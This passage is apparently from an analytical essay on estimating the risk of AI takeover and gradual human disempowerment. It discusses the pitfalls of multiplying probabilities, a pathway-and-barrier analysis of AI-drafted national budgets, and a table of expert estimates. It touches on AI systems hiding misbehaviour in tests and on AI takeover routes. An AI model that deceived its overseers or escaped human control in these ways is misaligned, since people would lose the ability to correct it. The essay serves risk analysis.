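Several improbable routes can therefore add up to a substantial risk. Partly blocking every route also reduces the risk more than completely blocking one. The best target is a step that all the routes share, such as the public failing to notice in time. If the five routes shared only that step and were otherwise independent, the total risk would be 17%, and halving the probability of that step alone would reduce it to 8.5%.

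The size of the real risk can't be inferred from this example, because nobody has measured any of these steps. Shifting every guess up or down by ten percentage points changes the total from 19% to either 7% or 38%. Nobody knows how much real routes depend on one another either, and in this example the total can be as low as 4% or as high as 19% depending on how much they do.

### When multiplying misleads

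*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reached the number in its title by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, and it openly discusses whether this method is a trick. Once readers accept that an outcome requires a long series of uncertain steps, a small result is nearly guaranteed. The paper warns that forecasters may overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, or may estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have already happened.

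The second error is easy to make. Suppose someone splits each of the four steps above into two and carelessly gives each half a 45% chance too. The total chance for five independent routes drops from 19% to under 1%, although nothing about the world has changed. The chance for each half should have been about 67%. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also assigns a probability to each premise of an argument, and puts the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. Carlsmith treats estimates based on those premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false.

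Multiplication can also exaggerate a risk. Someone who writes ten versions of one story, gives each a 4% chance and treats them as independent will calculate about a 34% chance that at least one happens. Many simple routes start from the same few assumptions about competition and useful AI, so counting them as independent could easily overstate the total risk.

### Possible, but how probable?

A reader can accept that every route is possible and still think them all far-fetched. Jedlička takes roughly this view of the gradual scenarios, calling their forecasts "rather unlikely" because they leave out how societies push back. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, which describes how people could lose power but offers little evidence that they will.

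*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to critics who ask where a solid probability could come from. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. This is a good answer to anyone who wants exact numbers before acting. But the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while there are no known past cases of a civilisation losing control to AI to study.

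A related charge is "Pascal's mugging", named after a story in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If any chance of a huge payoff counts, however tiny, the victim should hand it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but this will not persuade a sceptic who thinks the claims are baseless.

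### A claim that nothing could count against

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that fears of uncontrollable AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. His premises are that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that it is contradictory to imagine an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it.

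The objection that the argument contradicts itself is weak here, because simple routes don't require an AI to be foolish or intelligent enough to destroy the world. The objection about testing is more serious, because if a person takes misbehaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the AI is hiding something, no observation can change their mind.

By Bayes' rule, if finding serious misbehaviour in tests would raise the estimated risk, not finding it must lower the estimate. Suppose that tests would reveal such misbehaviour 60% of the time if things were going to end badly and 30% of the time if they were not. Finding it would raise a 10% risk to 18%, and a clean result would lower the risk to 6%. Anyone who found the July incidents alarming should therefore be at least slightly reassured by a year without any.

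Gradual disempowerment is harder to rule out, because people who expect it can always say that the loss will come later. They could make the claim testable by naming a date and something to measure. Sceptics who expect society to adapt "eventually" have the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that nobody can run an experiment on extinction, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. They propose estimating narrower probabilities instead, such as the chance that people detect a specified danger in time, or the chance that they can stop it after detecting it.

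### Checking one route from start to finish

In Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier approach, the analyst lists each transition on the way to a disaster, gives a separate argument for each, and asks what could block it. Evidence for one transition does not support the next. Blocking any transition essential to a route closes that route, but other routes may remain open.

As an example of gradual disempowerment, suppose finance ministries let AI systems draft national budgets because the drafts take a day and contain fewer errors. Ministers get used to approving them, and the officials who once drafted the budgets retire.

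| Transition | What would have to be true | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over the decisions | AI sets most spending, and legislatures usually pass its drafts | A rule that ministers choose the main totals first |
| They lose real influence | Ministers no longer make changes that matter, and elections no longer alter spending | A legislature with its own experts, who can write an alternative |
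| They lose the means of recovery | Nobody can prepare a budget without the AI, and a late budget would stop pensions | Practice without AI, and a law that extends the old budget |
| The loss becomes permanent | No country can ever retrain officials or build a different system | Time, textbooks and any country that kept the skill |

Officials already use AI a great deal, so it is easy to imagine them handing it the drafting. Showing that they had lost influence would take separate evidence, because a minister who reads a good draft and changes a tenth of it is still in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. To test for these, a parliament could have a trusted official plant a serious error in a practice draft and record whether the minister's staff catch it before a mock vote.

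The weakest part of this route is the claim that people would permanently lose the means of recovery, which is less likely than it first appears. Spain, for example, automatically extends the old budget when parliament fails to pass a new one, which would give officials time to relearn the work. Training a budget official takes only years, so something else would have to keep people from recovering, such as automated police that protect the arrangement or a rival country that punishes any delay.

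This route would be closed if legislatures kept experts who could write a different budget and voters could make the legislatures use it. But companies might still let AI make their investment decisions, and armies might let it choose their targets. The barriers could also fail together if the ministry, the legislature and the auditors all checked the budget with the same AI model, because all three approvals would then depend on that model's judgment.

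### What experts estimate

Sienicki and Sienicki offer no overall probability, but many others do. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes from a similar disagreement between LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton that at least one set of leading experts is fundamentally wrong.

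Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans. He gave this estimate after a colleague resigned in protest. He considers the risk from current models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

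In November, Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimated the chance of an AI takeover. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals run the world as humans do now, and that people would have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. He gave a figure for the coming year while speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes from his lectures in Toronto.

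Three sources give older figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a survey of AI researchers with a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament between subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting website Metaculus.

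| Who | What they estimated | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | – | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
| Subject experts, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Median 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Median 1% |
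| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Within three years | "Something like a coin flip" |

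Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in the questions being answered. Hubinger and Christiano both say roughly 10%, but Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years and Christiano's is for losing control within one. Christiano's two figures also rest on different assumptions. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years, and a 50% risk over that period would require about 21% a year. This fits his statement to Patel that the risk over the next year would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

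The choice of average can also make survey results confusing. If nine researchers answered 5% and a tenth answered 100%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 14.5%. Results can even be misreported. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts, whose organisers reported 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The organisers corrected their report after readers objected.

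Surveys also differ in who answers them. People who attend an event on AI risk have chosen to be there, which probably explains part of the Harvard result. Field finds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, know little about the main ideas in AI safety. This might make their estimates too low, but people who study AI risk often took it up because they were already worried.

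Some of the figures are also old, since the researchers answered in 2023. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He now sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

None of these figures measures gradual disempowerment on its own. The researchers' question comes closest, but it combines disempowerment with extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people, so a peaceful and prosperous loss of influence would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that anyone who adds up only the probabilities of catastrophes has assumed, usually without saying so, that the chance of permanent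 disempowerment without a catastrophe is zero.

Christiano's forecast for the coming year at least has a deadline, but it will still be hard to judge. A year without a takeover is 90% likely if the true risk is 10%, and 99% likely if it is 1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so a year without a takeover would be very weak evidence for the lower figure.
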